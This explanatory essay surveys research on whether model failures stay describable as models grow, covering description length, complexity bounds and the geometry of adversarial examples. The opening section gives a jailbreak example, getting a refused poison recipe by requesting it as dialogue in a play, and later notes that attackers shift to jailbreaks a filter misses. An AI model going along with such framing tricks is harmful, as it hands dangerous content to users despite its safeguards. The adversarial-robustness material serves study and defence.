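# Do a Model's Failures Stay Describable as Models Grow?

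## What does it mean for a model's failures to be describable?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. An image classifier, for example, labels photographs, and a language model continues text. All such models make mistakes. A model's *failure set* is the set of all inputs on which it produces a wrong or unwanted output. A developer who can describe in a sentence where a model goes wrong can warn users, collect more training examples of that sort, or send those inputs to a person. If the failures have nothing in common, these measures don't help much, and the developer has to improve the model across the board.

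An accuracy figure gives the size of a model's failure set and very little else about it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. That figure doesn't help predict whether the model will solve a particular problem from the set, even one known to be easy.

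Some kinds of failure have names. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. For example, changing every pixel in a photograph of a cat by an amount too small to see can make a classifier label it a toaster. A *slice* is a subset of data whose members share a recognisable property, such as photographs taken at night. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. Models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays often rely on the presence of a chest drain, a device that doctors typically use during treatment, so they frequently go wrong on the slice of patients without one. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce output it was trained to refuse. For example, a user whose plain request for a poison recipe is refused might get the recipe by asking for it as dialogue in a play.

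### Four meanings that come apart

"Describable" sounds like one property, and people who write about model failures use it for at least four.

Failures are describable in a geometric sense if they form connected regions in the space of possible inputs. A digital photograph, for example, is a list of numbers, which makes it a point in a space with one dimension for each number. In a connected region, one can gradually change one failure into another without passing through any input the model gets right.

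People who debug models usually want a short rule in human language that picks out the failures. Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, illustrate this with five questions about a picture. The model fails on "How many ducks are in the picture?", "How many roosters are in the puddle?" and "What are the ducks eating?", and it succeeds on "Do you see ducks in the puddle?" and "Are there many ducks playing?". The rule "contains both *how* and *many*" suggests that the model has trouble counting. The word "ducks" is also frequent, but it doesn't explain the failures because it appears both in questions the model gets right and in questions it gets wrong.

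We can judge such a rule by two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that the rule catches, here two out of three. *Precision* is the share of inputs matching the rule that are failures, here two out of two. (Eyuboglu and colleagues use "precision" slightly differently, to mean the share of a discovered group that belongs to the true slice.) It is easy to raise either number if the other is allowed to fall. For example, the rule "every question" has perfect coverage, and a rule that quotes one known failure word for word has perfect precision.

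Failures may also share a few causes inside the model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from earlier work, a classifier that sorts water birds from land birds and has come to depend on the background. This classifier will get both a gull in a car park and a sparrow beside a lake wrong. The two pictures look nothing alike and may be far apart in pixel space, but the same dependence on the background causes both errors.

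The weakest sense is that another program can predict the failures, whether or not anyone can explain how. Zhou and colleagues built predictors of this kind, which they call assessors. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands (logical reasoning, knowledge of a particular field, and so on), had a language model grade 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on those scales, and ran 15 language models on the questions. If a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, one should expect failure, because the system's ability on the second scale is 2 and the question requires 4. Assessors that used the demand levels predicted success on individual questions better than opaque predictors did, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were new to them. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) used only the probabilities that a language model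 assigns to the words of the prompt, before the model answers, and found a usable signal of coming errors on five benchmarks. Measurements over the whole sentence worked well, particularly for smaller models. For larger models, measuring at the specific words that annotators had marked as relevant brought substantial further gains, which may be weak evidence that prediction requires more inside knowledge as models grow.

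Hardly any of these four implies another. A connected region of failures can be too convoluted to describe in a sentence. A single internal cause can produce failures all over the input space, as in the bird classifier. A predictor with millions of parameters may be accurate without giving its owner a description short enough for a warning label. Zhou and colleagues make this complaint about earlier assessors, whose features were hard to interpret and carried over poorly to new kinds of data.

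Readers may disagree about when a description in words applies. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) asked native speakers of eleven languages and several AI judges to rate 179 pieces of model reasoning. The raters had to say whether the final answer was correct and, if it was wrong, whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They agreed on whether the answer was correct but not on the reason for the error. A list of reasons for failure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a model's failures are describable, at least until someone has checked that two people would sort the same failures in the same way.

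### Two expectations about growth

One expectation, *compression*, is that bigger models find simpler and more general solutions, so their remaining mistakes should come from a few consistent misunderstandings that people can name. This has some theoretical support. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that deep networks are biased towards simple fits to their data, and "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that adding parameters makes a network both more flexible and more strongly biased towards solutions that compress well.

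The rival expectation is *fragmentation*, in which the set of failures splits into many parts, with no short rule that covers them all. Developers notice the common, nameable failures and train them away, leaving a collection of oddities.

The work of Marty and colleagues shows how both could be true of the same learner at different times. They treat training as a trade-off between the complexity of what a model learns and the accuracy it gains. They predict that a network will learn a simple shortcut when it has little data and the features that determine the answer when it has more. With more data still, it may learn intricate cues that hold only in the places the data came from. They tested this by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The shortcut was the digit's colour, and the intricate cue was a watermark drawn from a set of random patterns.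 The networks switched between features as the theory predicts. One can extend this reasoning to where the networks fail. A network that relies on colour fails where colour misleads, which is a one-line rule. If it has memorised watermarks instead, it fails when they change, and saying exactly where would require listing the patterns.

"Growth" is also ambiguous, which probably explains some of the disagreement between the two camps. It can mean more parameters, more training data, higher accuracy, or more reasoning time (how much working a model writes out before it answers). The simplicity-bias argument is about parameters, while the watermark experiment varies data. Zhou and colleagues found that a language model's knowledge scores depend mostly on its size, while models that reason at length do better at logic, quantitative problems and, more surprisingly, tasks about other people's minds.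 If different sorts of growth remove different failures, the failures that remain may not be of the same sort either.

### Rules plus exceptions

Information theory offers a natural measure for comparing failure sets across models. Suppose a sender must tell a receiver which inputs in a test set a model got wrong. Both have the inputs, but only the sender knows the results. The sender can transmit some rules and then list whatever the rules get wrong. This is a *two-part code*, and the *description length* of the failures is the total number of bits, L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the rules H and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D once the receiver has the rules. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, presents the two-part code as the earliest and simplest form of the idea that finding regularity in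 data means compressing it. Hedderich and colleagues build their error-finding algorithm, PREMISE, on the same idea.

We can write a model's results as a string, with a 1 for each failure and a 0 for each success. Grünwald contrasts three strings of 10,000 digits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly nothing shorter than the string itself will reproduce it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order, and it compresses somewhat, but only because 1s are scarce. Failures like those in the third string have a fairly short description but no pattern. So a rule has to describe the failures in fewer bits than a plain list of rare events would take, which is harder than using fewer than 10,000 bits.

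The length of a plain list, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose k failures from n inputs. For large n this is approximately n × H(k/n), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. A list of 500 errors among 10,000 inputs takes about 2,860 bits.

Now suppose the sender can also use a rule that takes 30 bits to state, such as "contains *how* and *many*". Thirty bits is roughly what it takes to name two words from a vocabulary of 33,000. If 1,000 inputs match the rule and 400 of those are errors, the sender states the rule, then lists the 400 errors among the 1,000 matching inputs and the other 100 among the remaining 9,000. The total drops to about 1,790 bits. Although the rule has only 40% precision, it has 80% coverage and saves many times the 30 bits needed to state it.

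Next take a better model, with 100 errors on the same test set, of which 20 fall under the old rule.

| Cost in bits | Model with 500 errors | Model with 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list, no rule | 2,864 | 808 |
| Stating the rule | 30 | 30 |
| Errors among the 1,000 matching inputs | 971 | 141 |
| Errors among the other 9,000 | 793 | 660 |
| Total with the rule | 1,794 | 831 |

Inputs that match the rule still fail more often, at 2% against 1% overall, but the rule no longer shortens the description of the failures, because it takes 30 bits to state and saves only about 6.

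The better model's failures take fewer bits in total, 808 against 1,794, only because there are fewer of them, so the lower total is not a sign of compression in the sense of the previous section. A rule shortens the weaker model's list by over a third but does not shorten the stronger model's list at all. The rule stopped helping because most of the stronger model's 100 errors fall outside it, not just because there are fewer errors. If 80 of them had fallen under the rule, it would have cut the total from 808 bits to about 640.

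The size of the test set also matters, because stating the rule takes 30 bits however many inputs there are, while the saving grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With the same error rates, the rule that saved too little on 10,000 inputs would save about 32 bits on 50,000 and just break even. Marty and colleagues' account of learning similarly weighs a fixed penalty for the model against a benefit that grows with every example. A researcher who reports that a strong model's errors follow no pattern may therefore just have too few errors for a rule to save more bits than it takes to state. Comparisons between models are safest on equally large samples of errors.

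A deeper difficulty is that the figure of 30 bits depends on the description language. "Taken at night" takes few bits in a language that has a word for night and very many in a language of pixel values. Grünwald acknowledges that there is a principled way to assign a code length to the data given a rule, but that the length of the rule itself can be large under one code and small under another. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) adds that two-part codes are generally not the shortest available, and that for neural networks the answer depends on how precisely one writes down the parameters. At the very least, the researcher has to fix the language before looking at the errors, because otherwise it is always possible to invent a one-bit word that means "these 500 inputs".

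### Why size alone does not settle it

Description length can also be defined in a way that depends only slightly, if at all, on the choice of language. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes K by at most a constant. No program can compute K in general, so we can't use it to measure a failure set, but we can use it to prove what model size can and cannot imply.

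Take a task with two possible answers, such as whether a picture contains a bird. Let T be the function that gives the true answer for every input, M the function that the model computes, and F the function that equals 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right. With only two answers, being wrong is the same as differing from the truth, so F = M XOR T, where XOR gives 1 exactly when its two arguments differ. A program for F can run the program for M, run the program for T and compare the outputs. Hence

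K(F) ≤ K(M) + K(T) + c,

where c is the small fixed cost of the comparison. XOR also undoes itself: T = M XOR F, and M = T XOR F. The same argument then gives K(T) ≤ K(M) + K(F) + c and K(M) ≤ K(T) + K(F) + c, and rearranging the two yields

K(F) ≥ |K(M) − K(T)| − c.

So the failure set is at most as complex as the model and the truth together, and at least about as complex as the difference between them.

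If the truth takes 1,000 bits to specify and we ignore c, a crude 200-bit model must have a failure set of between 800 and 1,200 bits. A simple model can fail in complex ways because a classifier that always answers "yes", for example, fails on exactly the inputs whose true answer is "no", and specifying those inputs means specifying the whole task. For a 1,000-bit model, the range is 0 to 2,000 bits. It could be right everywhere, wrong only on pictures above a certain size, or wrong in a way that takes pages to describe. Growth from 200 to 1,000 bits therefore raises the upper bound and removes the lower bound, so the larger model's failure set can be complex but doesn't have to be.

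The floor does return if the model becomes much more complex than the truth, for instance by memorising accidents of its training data. Parameter count is a poor guide to whether this has happened, because it only limits how complex M can be, and a trained network may be far below that limit. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* reports that trained networks with more parameters can have a smaller compressed size than those with fewer, though it calls the reason an open question. This result does not carry over directly to a language model whose training data has grown too, since it has more facts to store.

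Outside yes/no tasks, only the ceiling still holds. When there are many possible answers, knowing that the model's answer is wrong does not reveal the right one, so T cannot be recovered from M and F. A model that returned elaborate nonsense on every input would still have a very simple failure set, because the set would contain every input.

The formula for F also explains why the description "wherever the model is wrong" is useless, even though it is very short and has perfect coverage and precision. It is short because it takes the true answers as given, and anyone who could look those up would not need the model. A useful rule must be one that a person or a program can check on a new input without knowing the right answer. This requirement is strict, because an exact rule for a yes/no model's failures would be as useful as the truth itself. Flipping the model's answer wherever the rule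 applied would produce a perfect model. Rules for real failures are usually much less exact. Flipping every answer under the 40% rule above would correct 400 errors and introduce 600.

### Ordinary failures and worst-case failures

Coverage, precision and description length all depend on the population the inputs come from, including the 10,000 in the worked example. That population is usually whatever users or a benchmark supply, and errors on such inputs are *ordinary* failures. A language model may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Bias and variance describe how far a model's errors are consistent rather than random. We can still sample and count ordinary failures, and a fix for 80% of them removes about 80% of the problem.

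*Worst-case* failures are those that an adversary can find by searching, even if they are very rare. If a model is wrong on one input in a billion, a random test of 10,000 inputs has about one chance in 100,000 of finding a failure, but an attacker who uses the model's responses to guide the search may find one in minutes. If a filter catches 80% of known jailbreaks, attackers will switch to the other 20%, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to how well the filter will work against the next month's attacks. For ordinary failures it can be enough to describe most of the set, but a defence that relies on a description of the worst-case failures has to cover every part of the set that an attacker can reach.

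A model's everyday mistakes and the successful attacks on it need not be equally describable. Nearly all the attacks might use one trick while the everyday mistakes have no clear pattern. It could also be that the everyday mistakes fall in a few weak subjects and the attacks vary with no visible limit.

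## Are adversarial examples isolated pockets or connected regions?

Adversarial examples are the most studied worst-case failures, and since 2013 researchers have disagreed about whether they are isolated points or large connected regions in the space of possible images. The answer matters because a rule might describe connected regions, while isolated points could hardly be described except by listing them.

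### Pockets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a picture's pixels that would make a neural network give it a chosen wrong label, and found one for every picture and network they tried. Random changes did far less harm. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, deliberate changes with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network still got 51% of them right.

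This contrast suggested that failures lie in "pockets" that random sampling around a picture would almost never hit. Szegedy and colleagues offered a possible explanation by comparing these pockets to the rational numbers. Every point on the number line has fractions arbitrarily close to it, but a point chosen at random has zero probability of being a fraction.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described a classifier that behaves like this. It labels a number "+" if it is a positive irrational or a negative rational. If the true rule is that positive numbers are "+", this classifier is right with probability 1 on a random number but has errors arbitrarily close to every input. They objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange classifier. The example also separates two senses of "describable",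 because the failures are completely scattered but can all be described as rational numbers.

A neural network's scores change continuously with its input, so any clear error has a small ball of other errors around it. This means the analogy can't hold literally. The open questions are how large these balls are and whether they connect.

One of Szegedy and colleagues' own results already counted against the idea that adversarial examples lie in accidental pockets. They trained separate networks on two halves of MNIST with no images in common. When they enlarged the changes designed for a network trained on one half to a typical size of 0.1, those changes fooled a network trained on the other half on up to 50% of images. Random noise of that size fooled it on under 3%. Two networks trained on different images would be unlikely to have the same accidental pockets in the same places.

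### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that needs no pockets. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. Suppose an attacker adds a tiny amount ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then raises the score by ε|wᵢ|, and since all these contributions have the same sign, the score rises by

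ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the total effect grows with n.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. With ε = 0.007, which is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and an average weight of, say, m = 0.01, the score rises by about 10.5. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions would cancel. Assuming all the weights are the same size, the typical change would then be about εm√n, or 0.027, which is nearly 400 times smaller. This explains why noise is harmless and a deliberate change is not, without assuming that failures are tiny or rare in the direction of the deliberate change.

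Engineers build neural networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore used the gradient of the network's loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. In one step, they changed every pixel by ε in its direction. With ε = 0.25, this made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. When they kept the direction fixed and varied ε, errors occurred over continuous ranges. They argue that any direction sufficiently aligned with the gradient produces errors, so adversarial examples fill "broad subspaces" and similar networks share them.

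The linear account is wrong in its literal form. Many common networks divide the space of inputs into pieces and are exactly linear within each one. If local linearity explained the errors, a picture and its adversarial version would usually lie in the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the line between them crosses many pieces, more than a line in a random direction does. This undermines the proposed mechanism but not the finding that the errors come in continuous stretches, since a network's output can change slope often and still keep rising.

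### How large are the regions?

One way to gauge a failure region's size is to count the perpendicular directions in which a step from the original picture lands inside it. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted them in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* using a geometric result. If each step must raise the loss by at least a fraction α of what a step of the same length along the gradient would, the largest possible number of mutually perpendicular steps is 1/α², rounded down, as long as the input space has that many dimensions. For example, if 15% of the gradient step's increase is enough to cause an error, there are 44 such directions.

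On MNIST, whose images have 784 dimensions, there were on average about 44 directions in which a step from an image fooled a simple network, and over 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the directions also worked on a second network. Random steps within the space that the directions span fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time, so the adversarial examples form a solid region rather than lying only along separate lines. For convolutional networks, which are more commonly used for images, the averages fell to 15 directions and about 2 that transferred. The steps were also long, with a length of 5. On the same digits, moving an image a distance of about 4 towards a real digit of another class is enough to change the label given by a basic linear classifier. The experiment therefore establishes that there are large adversarial regions at that distance,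 but it is weaker evidence about changes too small to see.

A failure region can also extend across different pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that changes a network's label for most photographs. Their algorithm goes through a set of images. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that does, then trims the pattern so that no pixel value changes by more than 10 on a scale of about 250. On 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, the patterns changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on which of six networks was attacked. A pattern computed from only 500 images still changed over 30% of the labels of new images.

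"Any photograph with this pattern added" is a rule with high precision. If each of 150,528 pixel values changes by a whole number between −10 and 10, stating the pattern in the two-part code takes at most about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, compared with 30 bits for "contains *how* and *many*". But the pattern has to be stated only once, and it can be added to any number of photographs. Anyone who has the network can also recompute the pattern with a short program and some images, so the description is short for a computer, although no word or phrase tells a person what the pattern is.

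Its coverage is also much worse than its precision. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained several nearly perpendicular patterns for the same network by shuffling the images. They then trained one network further on images altered with ten such patterns, but a new pattern computed afterward still changed 76% of the labels, down from 94%.

### Connected classes and connected failures

Most images altered with a universal pattern received one of a few labels, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that these labels occupy large regions of image space. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) asked whether all the inputs with a given label form a single connected region. They took two images that a network labels "puma", for example, and checked points along the straight line between them. If some points had another label, they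 took the midpoint, moved it back into the puma region if necessary, and repeated the procedure between that point and each of the two images.

They tested 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two ordinary photographs, a photograph and an adversarial example, and a photograph and a random image altered to get the same label. They found a path between the two images in every pair. The regions have complicated shapes, though. A random blend of two images from the same region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually fell outside.

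A region can be connected and still have holes. A ring is connected, but a loop that runs around it cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested for such holes in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*. They used the earlier path-finding method to join four images with the same label into a loop, then tried to fill the loop with a surface on which every point had that label. Where the surface entered another class, they split it into smaller patches and moved the points in the wrong class back. They filled all 6,000 loops they tried, across six ImageNet networks.

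As a control, Swaminathan and Akgün ran the procedure on an artificial region with a known hole. It left the loop around the hole unfilled whenever the hole was at least as large as the test's resolution, half a grey level per pixel. Its success on real networks therefore can't be explained by a tendency to fill every loop. The procedure could still miss smaller holes, because it checks labels only at sampled points. It also can't detect higher-dimensional holes, because it only fills loops with surfaces. Swaminathan and Akgün conclude that a network can be vulnerable near almost every image without its regions being fragmented.

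The failures within a connected class region may still be disconnected, however. The puma region contains both real pumas and inputs the network mislabels "puma", and removing the real pumas may split the remaining inputs into separate regions. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 10, the network labels all of them "puma", and the real pumas are those between 4 and 6. The class region is a single interval, but the failures form two. Failures can also be more connected than the class regions suggest, since an input mislabelled "puma" may lie beside one mislabelled "toaster".

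Dividing a high-dimensional space in two takes a boundary with at most one dimension fewer than the space itself. A thin set of real photographs, with fewer dimensions than that, could not divide the space, which is some reason to expect the failures to be connected. But the set of pictures a person would call a puma is thicker than the set of puma photographs, since it includes every photograph with a little noise added. The path experiments don't settle the question either. Their paths start from ordinary photographs, most of which the network presumably labels correctly, so they can join two failures only by passing through correct answers. A direct test would need a path between two failures on which the network is never right, and an image halfway between a puma and a toaster may have no right answer to check.

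### Why failures can be near everything

Connectedness doesn't explain why an error lies so close to almost every picture, but high dimension might. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) treats this explanation as compatible with the linear one. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*), studied a task simple enough for proofs. The network must tell which of two spheres a point is on, where the spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors in 20 million random tests. A deliberate search still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere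 were 1.25 apart.

They proved that the average distance d from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error satisfies

d ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p) / √n),

where p is the accuracy on that sphere, n is the number of dimensions, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and O(·) hides a constant factor. If the constant is 1, as in the curve they compared with their experiments, an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions puts the nearest error at an average distance of at most about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only raises this to 0.21.

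The proof shows that errors can be close to nearly every point on a sphere without being scattered in pockets, because they can form one connected region that is simple to describe. For a given error rate, the average distance to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, and so does the edge of a cap that holds only 1% of the surface, so nearly every point is close to the cap. Scattering the same errors around the sphere would shorten the average distance. In the trained networks, that distance was near the value for a cap.

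One of their networks was simple enough for them to write down its failures exactly. After a suitable rotation of the input, the network is wrong on the inner sphere wherever α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1. In one training run, well over half of the 500 coefficients fell outside the range that would guarantee no errors, although the network was almost never wrong on random points. This one-line inequality describes the failure set completely, but it contains 500 learned numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

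Errors on real images don't follow the bound so closely. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error set that contained 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Real classifiers' errors are thus much closer to the images than their error rates require, so something other than this geometric limit must account for the difference.

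### Regions that nearly fill the space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a paper from March, look for the explanation in the size of the class regions. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class c as the set of all images x to which the network assigns that class with high confidence:

{x : p(c | x) > 0.9}.

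To sample from the manifold for "cat", they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly change its pixels in the direction that raises the network's confidence in "cat". They stop when the confidence passes 0.9, then start again from fresh noise.

They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The *participation ratio* is (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ², where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the jth principal direction. It ranges from 1, when the samples vary in only one direction, to D, when they vary equally in all D directions. The other estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In high dimensions these distances are almost equal, so the closer their ratio is to 1, the higher the estimate. This second estimate is too low unless there are an enormous number of samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat it as a lower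 bound.

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and each photograph has 3,072 pixel values. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the region for a class had a participation ratio of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for the real photographs of that class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. An ordinary ImageNet network showed the same gap, with more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, also showed this gap, and its region for a string of random letters was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

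A region that extends in nearly every direction tends to lie close to a random point. Salvatore and colleagues calculate this for a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid includes the term (D − d)/6, which shrinks as d grows, and another term that depends on the ellipsoid's radii. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction.

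They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change every pixel slightly. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds, which lay further from random starting points. Even in the most robust networks, the manifolds had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. Nearly all the samples looked like noise to a person, but a few from the lowest-dimensional classes in the most robust networks were recognisable as deer, dogs or horses.

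The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, not the dimension of the regions. Every region has the full 3,072 dimensions, because the network's confidence changes continuously and a small ball of equally acceptable images surrounds each sample. Tiny pockets scattered evenly throughout the space would give as high a ratio as one enormous region, so the evidence that the regions are connected has to come from the path and loop experiments.

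The sampling method also makes the measured dimension depend on distance. If very small changes are enough to make a network classify noise images as cats, the resulting samples keep almost all the variation of the original noise. A high participation ratio therefore partly reflects how close almost every noise image is to a "cat". The comparison with people is also uneven, because it compares everything the network would accept with the photographs someone happened to collect. The correlation with robust accuracy is still informative, since nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension of their regions, but it doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

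### Interference between features

Another recent account looks for the cause inside the network. A network represents a property of its input, or *feature*, roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activations. It can store more features than it has dimensions if it lets the directions overlap a little, an arrangement called *superposition*. The strength that the network then reads off for feature j is

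aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summing over all i other than j,

where aᵢ is how active feature i is and vᵢ is its direction. The sum is interference. On ordinary inputs few features are active and the sum stays small. But an attacker who activates 100 other features by 0.2 each, when each overlaps with feature j by 0.05, adds 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading, as much as if feature j itself were fully active. This is Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic again, with features in place of pixels.

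Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, they found that more superposition made a network more vulnerable to these examples, and that training on them reduced superposition. They had only indirect evidence for a real image classifier, because nobody can yet measure or control superposition in such a model.

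Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026, first posted October 2025) predicted the attacks in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In a small linear network, the best way to make the network mistake one class for another depends only on the weights, not on the input. The input changes that a standard attack program found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all the classes perpendicular, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the training data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features, and 5% of the time when it did not.

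The evidence from more realistic networks depends on how tightly the features are packed. Stevinson and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 image classifier pass its information through two dimensions before choosing among ten classes. The overlaps between classes then predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, one per class, the correlation was 0.16. The two-dimensional version was also much less accurate, at 59% compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional version. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

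Failures caused by interference are describable in the sense that they share an origin inside the model, as did the errors of the bird classifier that relied on backgrounds. The bird classifier's mistakes were easy to state once someone noticed the background, but here the origin is a table of overlaps between directions. For example, Stevinson and colleagues describe an attack that changed a network's classification from "truck" to "car" and, along the way, raised its score for "ship" and lowered its score for "horse". A person could predict these changes from the table but wouldn't learn from it what to look for in the picture.

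### Large, connected and hard to describe

A region can thus be connected and huge and still have no short description in human language. The region that an ordinary network labels "cat" is probably an example. The path experiments suggest that such regions are connected, and the samples that Salvatore and colleagues drew are spread over almost the whole space. To a person, those samples look like static. "Static" is a short description, and for some purposes a good one. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to an MNIST network, it confidently classified 98% of them as digits. But the word doesn't distinguish the static that a network labels "cat" from the static that it labels "truck". It also doesn't cover the adversarial examples that matter in practice, which look like ordinary photographs.

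Adversarial examples can be described more briefly in terms of the network's geometry. Fawzi and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network's class boundaries curve sharply in only a few directions, which are much the same from one image to another. The space spanned by 200 of these directions, out of 3,072, contained about 60% of the length of a typical adversarial change, compared with 25% for a random change. They also found that the boundary near an ordinary photograph bends, on average, the opposite way from the boundary near a photograph that has been pushed just across it. A program can check which way the boundary bends near a new input without knowing the right answer, and they report that this check detects small adversarial changes very well. An attacker who knows about the check could probably evade it by pushing the image further.

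The length of the description therefore depends mostly on who has to read it. A program with access to the weights can use a gradient, a universal pattern or a table of overlaps, each of which covers many failures. A person who wants a readable warning about when the model will fail gets little from any of them. Robustness may make the failures easier for people to describe, since the few regions whose samples looked like real animals belonged to the most robust networks.

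## What happens to error regions as networks get larger?

Most experiments on adversarial regions are done on a single trained network. Finding out whether error regions split or merge as networks grow requires training the same kind of network at many sizes and measuring each one the same way.

### Counting regions on a plane

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) counted a network's decision regions in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*. They picked three training images at random and drew the plane through them, so that every point on it is a blend of the three. They then had the network classify a grid of points on the plane and counted the separate patches of points with the same label. The average count over many triplets is the network's *fragmentation score*.

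The plane has to pass near real images, because planes through images of random pixels show little structure. The networks gave almost the same label everywhere on those planes, and Somepalli and colleagues prove that a function that changes slowly enough is nearly constant over most of a high-dimensional cube.

One study trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and varied its width k, which sets the number of filters in each layer, from 1 to the usual 64. One set of networks learned from correct labels, and the other from data in which 20% of the images had random wrong labels. With the wrong labels, the average count over 1,000 planes was low for very narrow networks, rose to a sharp peak near k = 10 and then fell. With correct labels, the peak was weaker and came near k = 7.

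Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, repeated the measurement with a simpler network of four convolutional layers. They used widths from 4 to 64, changed 10% of the training labels at random, trained each network three times, and classified 2,500 points on each of 500 planes. The curve had the same shape and closely followed the networks' error on new images.

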